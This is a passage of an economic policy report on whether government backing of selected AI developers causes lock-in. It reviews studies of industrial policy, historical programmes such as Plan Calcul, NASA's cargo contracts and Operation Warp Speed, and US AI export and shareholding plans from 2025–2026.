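| Highly original patent | −1.4 | +7.0 | 3.6% |
| More than one further SBIR award | +9.3 | −0.7 | 3.1% |

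Firms that won open competitions did better than those that won conventional ones, even though a first open award was worth only about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for a conventional one. Howell and colleagues think that open competitions let firms show military officials uses for technology that the officials did not know about. A winner can then tell investors that a very large customer is interested. The arms maker Anduril won its first federal contract, an open award, in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in further defence contracts.

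The last row of the table gives the evidence on lock-in. American officials have long complained about "SBIR mills", firms that live on successive research awards and sell little. Winning a conventional award seems to push firms in that direction. The estimated increase in the chance of winning again is 9.3 percentage points, three times the average, but it is imprecise and statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. In a larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003, the estimate is more certain but smaller, at 3.2 points against an average of 46 per cent. So winning a narrow competition probably helps a firm to win again, though perhaps not by much.

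Open awards had no such effect in the main sample, but they were new, and firms may need years to learn to rely on them for income. Howell and colleagues looked for early signs of this in the 2020 applications and found that nearly all the open applicants were new to the programme. Among conventional applicants in 2019, about 40 per cent had won an Air Force award in the previous three years.

Open competitions attract more firms from places like Silicon Valley and more that already have venture capital, which might explain the competitions' success. To check, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before they tried an open one. Winning the open award still raised these firms' chance of a later defence contract by 16 percentage points. In a second check, conventional awards did more for patenting when the officials' request was vaguer. The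 effect on venture capital was weaker in both checks, so some of it may come from the kind of start-up that applies.

The study's lesson for AI is that a ministry that lists every feature it wants in a chatbot may end up describing the product its current supplier already sells. A tender that asks for a solution to a problem leaves more room for firms the ministry had not considered. But the study is about places in a government programme, where awards are small and every applicant is a small business. A firm that keeps winning $150,000 research awards has not locked others out of a market. An open tender for a frontier model would also still attract only the few companies that can build one.

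### After the subsidies end

The longest record of industrial policy's effects after support ended comes from South Korea. Between 1973 and 1979, its government promoted chemicals, electronics, metals and machinery. Firms needed government permission to borrow abroad, and the government guaranteed the loans of those it approved. For *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, Choi and Levchenko (2021) collected the loan contracts from the national archives and matched them to company accounts up to 2010.

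The data include 369 loans to manufacturers, averaging $51 million in 2015 dollars and together worth 17 per cent of the country's 1972 output. Only about 9 per cent of the firms in the data ever received one. The loans cost about 1 per cent a year after inflation. Many firms had to borrow on the unofficial domestic market, where lenders charged 30 to 40 per cent before adjusting for inflation, which averaged 14.5 per cent. The loans gave firms the same kind of advantage as the guaranteed loan in the earlier example, but several times larger.

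Officials might have lent to firms they expected to do well, so Choi and Levchenko compared firms by region and industry. The programme began after President Nixon withdrew a third of the American troops in South Korea and the Korean government decided it needed its own arms industry. It concentrated the new factories in nine southeastern regions, possibly because these were farthest from the North Korean border. Choi and Levchenko measured how much faster firms in the promoted industries grew than other firms in the southeast, then subtracted the same gap for the rest of the country. This removes growth shared by all southeastern firms, or by all firms in a promoted industry such as chemicals.

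On the study's most cautious estimate, doubling a firm's subsidised credit in the 1970s added 8.3 percentage points to its total sales growth between the early 1980s and the late 2000s, or 0.3 points a year. The effect was lasting but modest, leaving the firm's sales about 9 per cent higher than they would have been, almost three decades after the programme closed.

A simple comparison that ignores how officials chose the firms gives an estimate only about a third as large as one that accounts for it. Choi and Levchenko suggest that officials may have directed loans to firms with worse prospects than similar firms they passed over, or that errors in the loan records may have lowered the simple estimate. Under either explanation, this case does not fit the usual suspicion that governments take credit for backing firms that would have succeeded anyway.

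The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 15 points, and the estimate falls by more than two-thirds once the economists allow for the influence of subsidised firms on their neighbours. They found no sign that the favoured firms were already growing faster before 1973, but their main method's estimates for those years are so imprecise that they could hardly have detected a difference.

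If the subsidies had helped firms grow by pushing out rivals, the firms should have been able to charge more above cost. Choi and Levchenko found no effect on these mark-ups after 1981, and in the long run the firms became more productive and exported more. Korean exporters in the 1990s had little power over world prices, so they probably sold more because they had improved. However, the mark-up data begin only after the programme ended, so they would not show any market power that firms gained during the 1970s.

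Other research on the same programme is less favourable. A second study, by Minho Kim, Munseob Lee and Yongseok Shin, makes much the same comparison using production data from individual plants, according to NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy*. In a 2021 article for VoxDev, a website about development economics, they argue that the programme would have worked better without the rise in concentration and the misallocation of resources that came with it. Misallocation means that labour and capital went to plants that produced less with them than others would have.

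A later VoxDev article follows the three largest firms in each Korean sector. In 1972 they were on average 2.3 times as productive as the other firms in their sector, and by 2011 they were 8.8 times as productive, although most of their preferential treatment had ended by the 1990s. By this account the leaders stayed on top because they were more productive, which would not count as lock-in. But their early lead may have helped them become more productive, through the learning and scale effects that Arthur described. Choi and Levchenko's own model also lets firms learn by producing more. They calculate that Koreans would have been 3 to 4 per cent worse off without the programme, mostly because firms would have missed out on this learning.

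Neither result shows whether the subsidies kept new firms from starting. Choi and Levchenko include only companies that were already operating before 1973, so they compare subsidised incumbents with unsubsidised ones. If cheap credit for a few large firms discouraged someone from founding a better company in 1978, the data would not show it. This gap matters for AI because critics worry most about challengers that don't exist yet. The comparison also comes from a country where credit was very scarce, which is not the case for the leading American developers.

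### Backing newcomers and then choosing among them

China's support for shipbuilding is almost the reverse of the Korean case. From 2006, national and provincial governments helped practically anyone who wanted to open a shipyard, and they chose favourites only later. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) asked how this affected the industry and which kinds of subsidy were worth the money.

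Nobody had published figures for the subsidies, so the economists inferred them. They used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to build a model in which firms decide whether to enter, how much to invest, how many ships to build and when to quit. They then estimated how far the costs of Chinese yards fell once the policy began, compared with earlier years and, where possible, with yards abroad. They treated the fall as the subsidy, so their estimate may include savings that had other causes. They could also use the model to simulate the industry with each kind of support removed.

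China's support for shipbuilding totalled an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion). More than two-thirds of this helped new yards to open, for example by providing cheap land. Between 2006 and 2013, the policy raised the number of firms entering by 120 per cent, investment by 140 per cent and China's share of the world market by more than 40 per cent. About 70 per cent of the new business came at the expense of yards in Japan and South Korea.

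Chinese shipbuilders earned only 18 yuan of extra profit over their lifetimes for every 100 yuan of subsidy. Entry subsidies did worst because they drew in small, inefficient yards that stood idle when ship prices fell. Production and investment subsidies went mainly to larger, more efficient yards and brought in 153 yuan of revenue for every 100 yuan spent. The programme as a whole looks better if its aim was cheaper shipping. Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6 per cent and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, though they do not estimate the net benefit of that trade.

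After the financial crisis, Beijing stopped new shipyards from opening and drew up a "White List" of firms to receive priority for support, hoping to create national champions. In the economists' simulations, directing money to the yards with the lowest costs greatly reduces the waste, so selecting firms can work better than supporting all of them. But officials favoured state-owned yards over the lowest-cost ones. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019) say in an earlier column, *Industrial policy*, that the list left out the most efficient firms.

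This complicates the advice one might take from Aghion and colleagues. Dividing support among existing manufacturers may make them compete, but paying anyone to start a shipyard attracts many inefficient ones. A government that opened an AI programme to every applicant to prevent lock-in could spend a great deal on developers that will never train a competitive model. If it chooses among them, it needs a measure of quality that politically favoured firms can't easily get around. A shipyard's costs are fairly easy to measure. Officials can compare AI models on tests, but the rankings change quickly, and a White List of developers that was accurate in January could be wrong by the summer.

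The shipbuilding case also shows that a country can succeed without entrenching a single firm. China took much of the world market, and its industry was still badly fragmented at the end. This is relevant to supporters of selection who mainly want to beat a foreign rival, although the policy cost China a lot of money.

### Political connections

Governments can also favour firms outside formal programmes. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) examines firms in Italy that employed local politicians, using combined records of firms, workers, patents and elections from 1993 to 2014. It tests whether these connections help firms grow and whether they make firms more innovative.

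Successful firms can attract politicians, so the selection problem is at least as bad here as with subsidies. The economists dealt with it by comparing firms that employed a politician from the winning side of a close local election with firms that employed one from the losing side. The two groups were much alike before the vote, but afterwards only the first employed a politician whose side was in power.

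Connected firms were more likely to survive and grew faster in sales and employment, but not in productivity. Across the economy, market leaders were much more likely than smaller competitors to employ politicians and much less likely to innovate. The economists call this pattern the leadership paradox.

Of these findings, this one comes closest to the lock-in that critics of AI policy describe, because the firms lasted longer without becoming more productive, whereas the Korean firms had become more productive. Connections in Italy probably helped firms deal with bureaucracy and regulation, which AI developers also face when they need permits for data centres and power lines. But the firms in the study sought out the politicians, so the results concern influence that companies acquire for themselves. A government might choose AI developers through a public competition precisely to avoid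 such influence. Longer survival also doesn't establish lock-in, because a better rival can still overtake a firm that survives for years.

### When the state is AI's customer

Two studies deal directly with AI, though an older and narrower kind than chatbots. Both are about Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software, which governments buy to identify people in surveillance video.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied whether firms that work for the police can use the data they gain to build better commercial products. Police contracts also bring money and prestige, so comparing firms with and without contracts would not isolate the effect of data. The economists instead compared firms that had contracts with police agencies that had many surveillance cameras, and so could provide more video, with firms that had contracts with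 agencies that had few. After winning their contracts, firms working for the agencies with many cameras produced substantially more commercial software than the others.

This is good evidence for the second step of the lock-in claim, that selection improves a firm's position. Government contracts gave firms police data that they could not easily buy and that was useful in other markets. The advantage could grow if better products brought in more contracts. The study does not show that rivals without police data were unable to catch up, so the advantage may not have been permanent.

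Language models depend less on government data, because no ministry controls the main supply of text. Such data, including health records and tax cases, could matter more in particular fields. A state could limit any one developer's advantage by giving several developers access to the same records, which would be harder to do with cash.

In the second study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Andrew Kao combined records of police contracts with reports of protests across China. They found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition software. To test whether the software then reduced protest, they used the weather, since people are more likely to demonstrate on a fine day. Fine weather led to a smaller increase in protests where the police had already bought more of the software.

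Firms with contracts also benefited, as they went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers and were more likely to export. The economists detected no harm to firms without contracts. At least for a period when the market was growing quickly, this counts against the simplest version of the lock-in claim, in which every advantage for a chosen firm comes at the expense of the rest.

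This study is the only one of the group that offers much evidence on the influence claim. The state changed what companies made by being a good customer, without having to threaten them. But the product was a surveillance tool, and its buyers wanted it to be accurate. Pressing a chatbot to give a flattering account of a protest would usually make it less accurate, and the developer would have to sell it to customers who might notice. A firm that earns most of its money from the state might plausibly make such a change anyway, but the study is weak evidence that a developer with hundreds of millions of private users would.

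### Agreement, and the distance to frontier AI

Economists are less dismissive of industrial policy than they used to be. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2023) reviews the change. Much of the older research recorded whether protected industries did well or badly, which reveals little about the effect of protection when governments protect some industries because they are failing and others because they are promising. Newer studies measure policies more carefully and look for comparisons like those described here. Their findings are generally more favourable, especially about East Asia, though Juhász, Lane and Rodrik stress that results depend on the setting.

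Researchers broadly agree that government support can change which firms and countries make a product, sometimes for decades. They also tend to agree that the design of a policy matters more than whether a government has one. Barwick and colleagues repeat Rodrik's observation that East Asian governments often made support conditional on performance, while Latin American ones had no way to drop firms that did badly. The team found something similar in shipbuilding, where returns rose once officials applied criteria, even flawed ones.

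Economists agree less about whether the benefits exceed the costs. *Industrial Policy*, by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, reviews shipbuilding programmes in Europe, Japan, South Korea and China and finds a mixed record, particularly when judged by people's welfare instead of the industry's growth. In Choi and Levchenko's model, South Korea's programme raised welfare, but that result depends on assumptions about how firms learn.

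Most of these economists studied growth and productivity, so there is little evidence on lock-in itself. They seldom observed whether a better or cheaper competitor tried to enter and failed. The Air Force and Italian studies come closest, and both point to the danger that government favour rewards firms for being good at dealing with the government. Neither the Korean nor the Chinese research supports the stronger claim that any firm a state backs will become impossible to displace.

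Frontier AI differs from all these industries in ways that affect the conclusions, including how few firms there are. Statistical methods need many winners and many near-misses, and a government choosing among six developers provides neither. Even if the contest were perfectly fair, researchers could not separate the effect of winning from the quality of the winner. They will have to rely more on case histories and contract terms, and less on regressions, than they do for other industries.

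Costs also behave differently in shipbuilding and AI. Once a shipyard is busy, each extra vessel costs more to build, which leaves orders for other yards. An AI developer can spread the cost of training over more customers, so it gains more from a large early customer base than a shipyard does, and evidence from shipbuilding may understate the risk of entrenchment. However, a leading model lasts for months rather than the decades a shipyard does, so an advantage that depends on having the best current model could disappear before the government has finished paying for it.

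South Korea and China were also catching up, so their officials could look at Japanese factories to see what a successful steelworks or shipyard needed. A government backing frontier AI developers has no such example to copy. Its position is more like that of the Air Force when it admitted that it didn't know what to ask for. This is a reason to expect more mistakes in choosing firms, and to value arrangements that make mistakes easy to correct.

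Finally, the studies of steel and shipbuilding concern products that do not express opinions. Only the work on facial recognition examines whether government support for a firm also changes the character of its products, and it does not look at speech. The claim that government selection shapes model values therefore needs other evidence.

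## Historical cases of governments backing a few firms

When a government chooses among half a dozen developers, there is too little data for much statistical analysis, so the closest precedents for AI are individual programmes. From 1966, France built up one computer company to compete with IBM. From 1993, the US Department of Defense encouraged its suppliers to merge. In 2006, NASA began paying smaller companies to develop cargo spacecraft, and in 2020 the US government backed six Covid vaccines at once. The details that matter for lock-in are how many firms each government chose and on what test, whether firms that lost could compete again, when support ended and what happened to competition.

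### France's Plan Calcul

Charles de Gaulle's government approved Plan Calcul in July 1966, after two setbacks. General Electric had taken control of Bull, the largest French computer maker, and the US government had refused export licences for American computers that France's atomic energy commission wanted for its work on the hydrogen bomb. The French government responded by backing a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), which French electronics groups formed that December from smaller computer businesses they owned. Bull had far more customers, but its majority owner was American.

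CII received subsidies from 1967 and preference in government purchasing. The plan cost more than $100 million in its first five years. Officials had hoped to create an ordinary commercial business. According to *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history drawn from the programme's archives, the state instead became its funder, entrepreneur and client.

Mounier-Kuhn's *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* describes how IBM kept its hold on large parts of the government-controlled sector as well as on private business. Senior officers in military air defence argued that changing their signal-handling system would endanger national security, and the government let them stay with IBM. Civilian air traffic controllers had to switch to CII's machines, which were incompatible with IBM's. High switching costs did lock customers in, but this protected IBM, the company the government was trying to displace.

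Time magazine reported that after nearly nine years, France gave up and approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull. Honeywell Bull was the company France had passed over in 1966, under new ownership since Honeywell bought General Electric's computer business, and it now absorbed CII. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the champion policy lasted from the mid-1960s until the mid-1980s, with Bull taking CII's place, so French governments seem to have cared more about having a champion than about which firm it was.

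The plan worked differently for peripherals, the equipment that connects to a computer. According to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les périphériques, un objet central*, competitive tenders and a wide choice of suppliers preserved competition. SPERAC, the nearest thing to a national champion, did not last long. But many makers of office machines and telecommunications equipment already produced peripherals, so this market would probably have been easier to enter whatever the government did.

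### Encouraging defence suppliers to merge

In 1993, at a dinner one guest named the Last Supper, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Perry told 20 to 25 industry leaders that the shrinking post-Cold War budget could not support all their companies. He urged them to merge but let them choose their partners. That July, the Defense Department agreed to pay restructuring costs, such as closing plants and laying off workers, through contracts whose price depended on the supplier's costs. It did so partly at the industry's request, according to *Defense Industry Restructuring*, testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency.

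This only loosely counts as selection, because the department did not choose the winners. Officials had to expect that a merger would save the department money or preserve a critical capability. From 1994, a senior official also had to certify that the forecast savings were based on audited figures.

GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) reports that the Defense Department had paid $314.7 million towards seven mergers by the end of 1997 and estimated the savings at about $2.5 billion. GAO confirmed that costs had fallen but could not trace the effect on contract prices. It also found that some savings would have happened anyway. For example, Lockheed Martin credited its merger with 1,153 job cuts at a unit where Lockheed had already planned to cut 849. More than 60 per cent of the payments went to two deals that the companies had announced in 1992, before the policy existed.

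The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to five. This overstates how concentrated the whole market was, since the five largest contractors received 31.3 per cent of defence contract spending in 2000, up from 21.7 per cent in 1990. But the number of suppliers fell sharply for particular weapons. Between 1990 and 1998, the number of American makers of tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, and the number of makers of fixed-wing aircraft fell from eight to three. All ten categories the department lists lost suppliers in the 1990s, and none had more in 2020 than in 1998.

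Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, measured how four large mergers affected contracts. They divided defence purchases into 97 product markets and followed them from 1985 to 2001. A merger between two missile makers, for example, raises concentration in missiles but not in catering, so Carril and Duggan could compare markets where the merging firms overlapped with markets where they did not.

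They estimate that a merger of two firms that each hold 10 per cent of a market would raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points from an average of 42 per cent. The share spent through cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a supplier's costs and add a fee, would rise by 5 points from about 15 per cent. As a check, they looked at the markets that Lockheed Martin's planned merger with Northrop Grumman would have affected most. The Department of Justice blocked that merger in 1998, and they found no similar rise in uncompetitive awards in those markets.

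The mergers did not clearly make the government pay more. Across 194 major weapons programmes, a contractor's merger was associated with total costs 1 to 2 per cent higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Carril and Duggan think the government's power as the main or only buyer held prices down. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of private customers would not face that restraint. Carril and Duggan's data contain no unit prices and end only a few years after the mergers, too soon to show much about innovation. If the mergers let every supplier charge more, comparing merged firms with the rest would not detect the increase.

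The government may not deserve most of the blame, either. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, argues that foreign competition, financial pressure and falling budgets were already pushing the defence industry to consolidate. The military build-up of the early 1980s had also left more firms dependent on defence. Between 1977 and 1985, the number of industries that sold at least a tenth of their output to the military, directly or indirectly, rose from 21 to 45. The two 1992 deals support Mullins's argument, but Carril and Duggan show that the five largest contractors' share had been roughly flat for nine years before it began to climb in 1994. The policy probably sped up a consolidation that would have happened anyway. The department helped block the 1998 merger, but it could not easily restore the rivals it had already lost.

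### NASA's commercial cargo programme

NASA planned to retire the space shuttle in 2010, which would have left the International Space Station about 40 tonnes short of supplies over the following five years. It budgeted $500 million to help companies develop replacements, according to GAO's *Commercial Partners Are Making Progress, but Face Aggressive Schedules* (2009). NASA left much of the design to the applicants, as the Air Force does in its open research awards. It paid a fixed amount whenever a company reached an agreed milestone, such as raising private money or completing a test.

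NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler in 2006, when SpaceX was four years old and had never reached orbit. Rocketplane Kistler won $207 million and promised to raise roughly twice as much privately, but could not. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after the company repeatedly missed milestones (Spaceflight Now, *NASA to open new competition for space transportation seed money*, 2007). Because NASA paid by results, it had spent only about $32 million on the company. It offered the remaining $174.7 million in a new competition and gave bidders 30 days to respond (Satellite Today, 2007).

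Only smaller companies bid in the first competition, according to FlightGlobal. Orbital Sciences, an established maker of small rockets and satellites, won the second with its own proposal, after earlier partnering with Rocketplane Kistler, whose team lost. During that brief partnership, Orbital promised to invest $10 million, but it withdrew when the two companies could not agree on a business plan, according to *Orbital To Pull Out of Rocketplane Kistler's COTS Team*.

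SpaceX's capsule reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's in September 2013, both late. GAO told Congress in 2011 that the programme had received another $300 million, on top of the fixed payments, for extra milestones to reduce risk. NASA had made a much larger commitment in December 2008, when it awarded delivery contracts worth $1.6 billion to SpaceX and $1.9 billion to Orbital, although neither company had flown the rocket it would use. Those contracts may have done as much as the milestone payments to keep both companies going.

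### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020, aiming to deliver the first doses of a Covid vaccine by January 2021. It backed six vaccines, two using each of three technologies, which reduced the risk that one scientific problem would make the whole programme fail. If each vaccine had an independent 40 per cent chance of arriving in time, backing one would have meant a 60 per cent chance of failure, and backing six would have cut that to about 5 per cent.

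The government paid companies to manufacture doses before their trials had finished, knowing it might have to throw some away. The Food and Drug Administration then used the results of large trials to decide which vaccines people could receive. By August 2020, the government had awarded Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, about $2.5 billion for development and a first order. Pfizer took no American development money for the vaccine it made with BioNTech, but it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators allowed their use. The agency authorised both vaccines for emergency use that December.

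Johnson & Johnson's vaccine followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The vaccines from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi and GSK never reached the American public. Firms outside the programme could still apply for authorisation, but none had brought a Covid vaccine to the US market by autumn 2023, when the government handed most purchasing to the private market. Johnson & Johnson had withdrawn by then, leaving three suppliers. A newcomer had become one of the two leaders, but a company without early federal money had little chance of catching up.

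### Which designs went with entry

| | Firms backed | Main test | Could losers return? | End of support | Competition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Calcul | One main computer maker | French control | Bull did, by absorbing CII | No clean end; favour passed to Bull | IBM stayed dominant |
| Defence mergers | No set number; seven mergers paid for by the end of 1997 | Expected savings or a critical capability | Rarely | No end date at the outset | Fewer suppliers and fewer competitive awards |
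| NASA cargo | Two, then one replacement | Technical and financial milestones | Yes, in a new competition | Development aid ended in 2013; delivery contracts continued | Two new suppliers, then growing reliance on one |
| Warp Speed | Six vaccines | Clinical trials and a regulator's decision | Yes, but without early aid | Most federal buying ended in 2023 | Three suppliers |

NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler because it had paid out less than a sixth of the award and could offer the rest to another firm. France had no other candidate, so dropping CII meant abandoning the plan. Paying in stages protects competition only if another firm can receive the unspent money.

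The number of firms at the start did not reliably predict the outcome. The defence industry had dozens of contractors and lost most of them, while NASA began with only two and still managed to replace one. Mergers do more lasting damage to competition than failed bids, because a losing bidder keeps its engineers and can try again, while a firm bought by a rival cannot.

Outside customers also mattered. SpaceX launched commercial satellites and Moderna sold vaccines abroad, so both had to satisfy buyers independent of the US government. CII depended much more on the French state. A firm in that position has less reason to improve its product and more to lose by refusing an official's request.

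The programmes also differed in funding. NASA and Warp Speed were spending new money, while the Pentagon's budget was shrinking. The Department of Defense cites research finding that defence mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military budgets were falling, compared with $4.5 billion during the nine years of growth after the September 2001 attacks. A government that supports AI developers during a boom might therefore see more new firms enter the market than the Pentagon did, even with a similar policy. If investment collapsed, officials might end up arranging mergers too.

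### SpaceX becomes an incumbent

Boeing and Lockheed Martin were combining their rocket businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, when NASA chose SpaceX. The venture dominated large military launches, and NASA's support alone did not open that market to SpaceX. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete and gained certification only in 2015.

NASA then began to depend more on SpaceX. Northrop Grumman, one of the five big defence contractors, bought Orbital's successor in 2018. The version of the company's rocket then in use relied on parts from Russia and Ukraine. It last flew in August 2023, and the company's cargo craft then began flying on SpaceX rockets. NASA still had contracts with two cargo suppliers, but a grounded SpaceX rocket could stop both.

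Much the same happened with astronauts. When NASA announced the end of the cargo development programme, it hoped that American companies would carry crews as soon as 2017. It chose SpaceX and Boeing to do this. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020, but Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024 and returned without its two astronauts. They came back with SpaceX the following March.

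In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump suggested cancelling government contracts with Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, then withdrew the threat within hours. Each man could have seriously harmed the other, and NASA had no other American vehicle ready to take its astronauts to the International Space Station. Sitaraman and Pascal describe this danger of a government depending on its supplier.

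Whether SpaceX is locked in is harder to judge. Its reusable rockets made launches cheaper, so much of its lead reflects a better product. Rivals can still win work. In April 2025, the US Space Force planned to give SpaceX 28 of 54 future launches, United Launch Alliance 19 and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin seven. But a second supplier is useful only if it can fly when the first cannot. Similarly, a ministry with contracts for two AI models could lose both at once if they ran in one company's data centres.

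### How far the cases apply to AI

These programmes are famous because they went unusually well or badly. A critic of selection could add Concorde to the list, and a supporter could add Airbus. It is impossible to tell from four cases how often a design works, or to separate its effects from those of the technology, the budget and the people in charge. For example, nobody can know whether NASA's milestone payments would have worked as well without SpaceX.

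Success was also easier to recognise in these programmes. A spacecraft either reaches the station or doesn't, and a vaccine trial compares infections in two groups. Even with weapons, officials can measure range and failure rate, though they may argue over which measure matters. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, and a developer can train it to do well on a known test without making it much better at anything else. Laye's proposal to copy Warp Speed for AI would therefore be harder to carry out, because officials would have no obvious equivalent of a clinical trial for deciding which developers to drop.

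Governments could pay for narrower results, such as software that processes benefit claims with fewer errors than the current system. But whoever writes the test also influences the product. NASA's docking requirements had no political content, but a milestone that required a chatbot to give "balanced" answers about immigration would be quite political, and the developer would have to satisfy the government's idea of balance before it got paid.

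## How the United States has backed AI developers since 2025

The Department of Commerce chooses which packages of American AI to promote abroad by deciding whether each one serves the national interest, without writing a test for the models. In November 2026 it picked 33 packages. Since 2025, other parts of the government have signed defence contracts with AI developers, bought chatbots for civilian agencies, opened laboratories to private partners and offered land for data centres. The most contentious ideas, that the government should own shares in frontier developers or guarantee their debts, have been proposed but not adopted.

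### The export programme

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to spread American AI abroad and make other countries less dependent on technology from US adversaries. In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Groups of companies submitted 78 applications between 1 April and 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials had hoped to decide on each application within about twelve weeks, which would have been late September for the last applicants. The Commerce Department announced its first 33 choices on 16 November, by which time it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence".

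Each application comes from a consortium, a group of firms that together offer everything a foreign buyer needs to run AI. The Department of Commerce divides the package into five layers: computing hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for particular uses such as healthcare. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, although officials can make exceptions. The AI model's owner must normally be at least 51 per cent American too. An open-weight model can be foreign-owned if an American-owned company installs and supports it and the developer does not come from a "country of concern". An American firm could therefore include a French open-weight model in its package, but not a Chinese one.

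One firm, the anchor member, leads each consortium and deals with officials on its behalf. According to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), only 19 companies lead the 33 packages, because several lead more than one. They include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud software and combines its models with models from other developers, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

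The list of consortium leaders is a poor guide to which frontier developers will gain. A consortium has to include the biggest supplier, by value, of each layer, and a firm can join any number of consortia. A developer whose model is in ten packages may sell more than a developer that leads a single package. Smaller model suppliers do not have to be members, so a developer could profit from the programme without joining a consortium.

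The day before the announcement, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials would soon unveil a list of over two dozen AI "national champions", including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*. The press used the phrase for the chosen American firms, but in the programme's rules a "National Champion Enterprise" is a foreign company. In exceptional cases, a package for one country can use that country's own supplier of hardware or models, so a package for Japan might run a Japanese model on American chips. The programme could therefore help a foreign developer keep its home market.

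### What designation is worth

Officials may, at their discretion, promote a designated package to foreign buyers, handle its members' export licence applications more quickly, introduce the members to foreign governments and refer them to federal lenders. Designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale, and officials can also support a rival package or a company outside the programme.

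Companies could already get diplomatic help without designation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits government advocacy with $383 billion of deals between January 2025 and October 2026, compared with $73.4 billion over the same period of the Biden administration. All of these deals came before the first designations. The total covers more than AI, and some of the deals would surely have gone ahead anyway, so it is hard to say how much advocacy adds. Companies outside the export programme can still ask for this help. The department's *AI Consortia* page describes the programme as an addition to the department's existing services.

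Faster licences may be worth more than introductions. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two equally good packages for a $2 billion data centre and loses $20 million for every month of delay. If designation cuts the wait for a chip licence from six months to two, it is worth $80 million to the buyer, or 4 per cent of the price. That could decide a close contest, but it would not offset a 20 per cent higher price for the same performance.

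Federal finance could matter most. Applicants can ask for loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and even equity investment, although each agency applies its own lending standards. So far, designation gives applicants only priority. If federal lenders offered cheap credit only to buyers of designated packages, the programme would work like the guaranteed loan that let one developer outlast another in a price war, except that the credit would go to the developer's customers.

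The number of winners understates how hard the first round was for newcomers. Each consortium's leader needed experience selling abroad and the capacity to deliver in several countries, and the consortium had to cover all five layers. A start-up with one good product usually needed a larger company to include it in a consortium. A second round opened on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers that deal requires. This suits specialist firms better, though a start-up still has to find the foreign buyer first.

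Foreign customers could become locked in even if American competitors do not shut each other out. A ministry that buys its hardware, data systems and security from one group may find them expensive to replace, as French air defence officers found with their IBM computers in the 1960s. The risk is smaller for the AI model when a package can run several, as Salesforce's can, because the ministry could change models and keep everything else.

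Because officials have so much discretion, the programme may increase the government's leverage over AI firms more than it locks in incumbents. They use no scoring formula, and a firm that sells abroad has to worry about how they will treat its next licence application. None of the four considerations they list for choosing packages concerns the political content of a model's output, but one is how far a proposal advances the goals of the president's order, which officials can interpret broadly.

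### Shares in AI companies

The precedent for a federal shareholding is the Intel deal of August 2025. The government paid for its 9.9 per cent stake mostly with money it had already promised the company, including $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so officials gained little formal control. But they had plenty of leverage before the deal. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and the company then gave up shares for money it had expected to receive as grants.

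Talk of similar stakes in AI developers became public in June 2026. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Jackson Chen, 2026) reported that officials were discussing one in OpenAI but had not settled the details. In July, the Financial Times described a proposal from OpenAI under which the leading American AI companies would each put 5 per cent of their shares into a single government vehicle (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake*, 2026). OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in March.

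Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the plan would let the public share in AI's profits. It would follow the model of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI had proposed a "public wealth fund" of this kind in a policy paper in April. The benefit to each citizen would be small at first. Divided among about 340 million Americans, $42.6 billion is roughly $125 each, and a 4 per cent dividend on that would be $5 a year. The payments would become significant only if the shares rose enormously or many companies joined.

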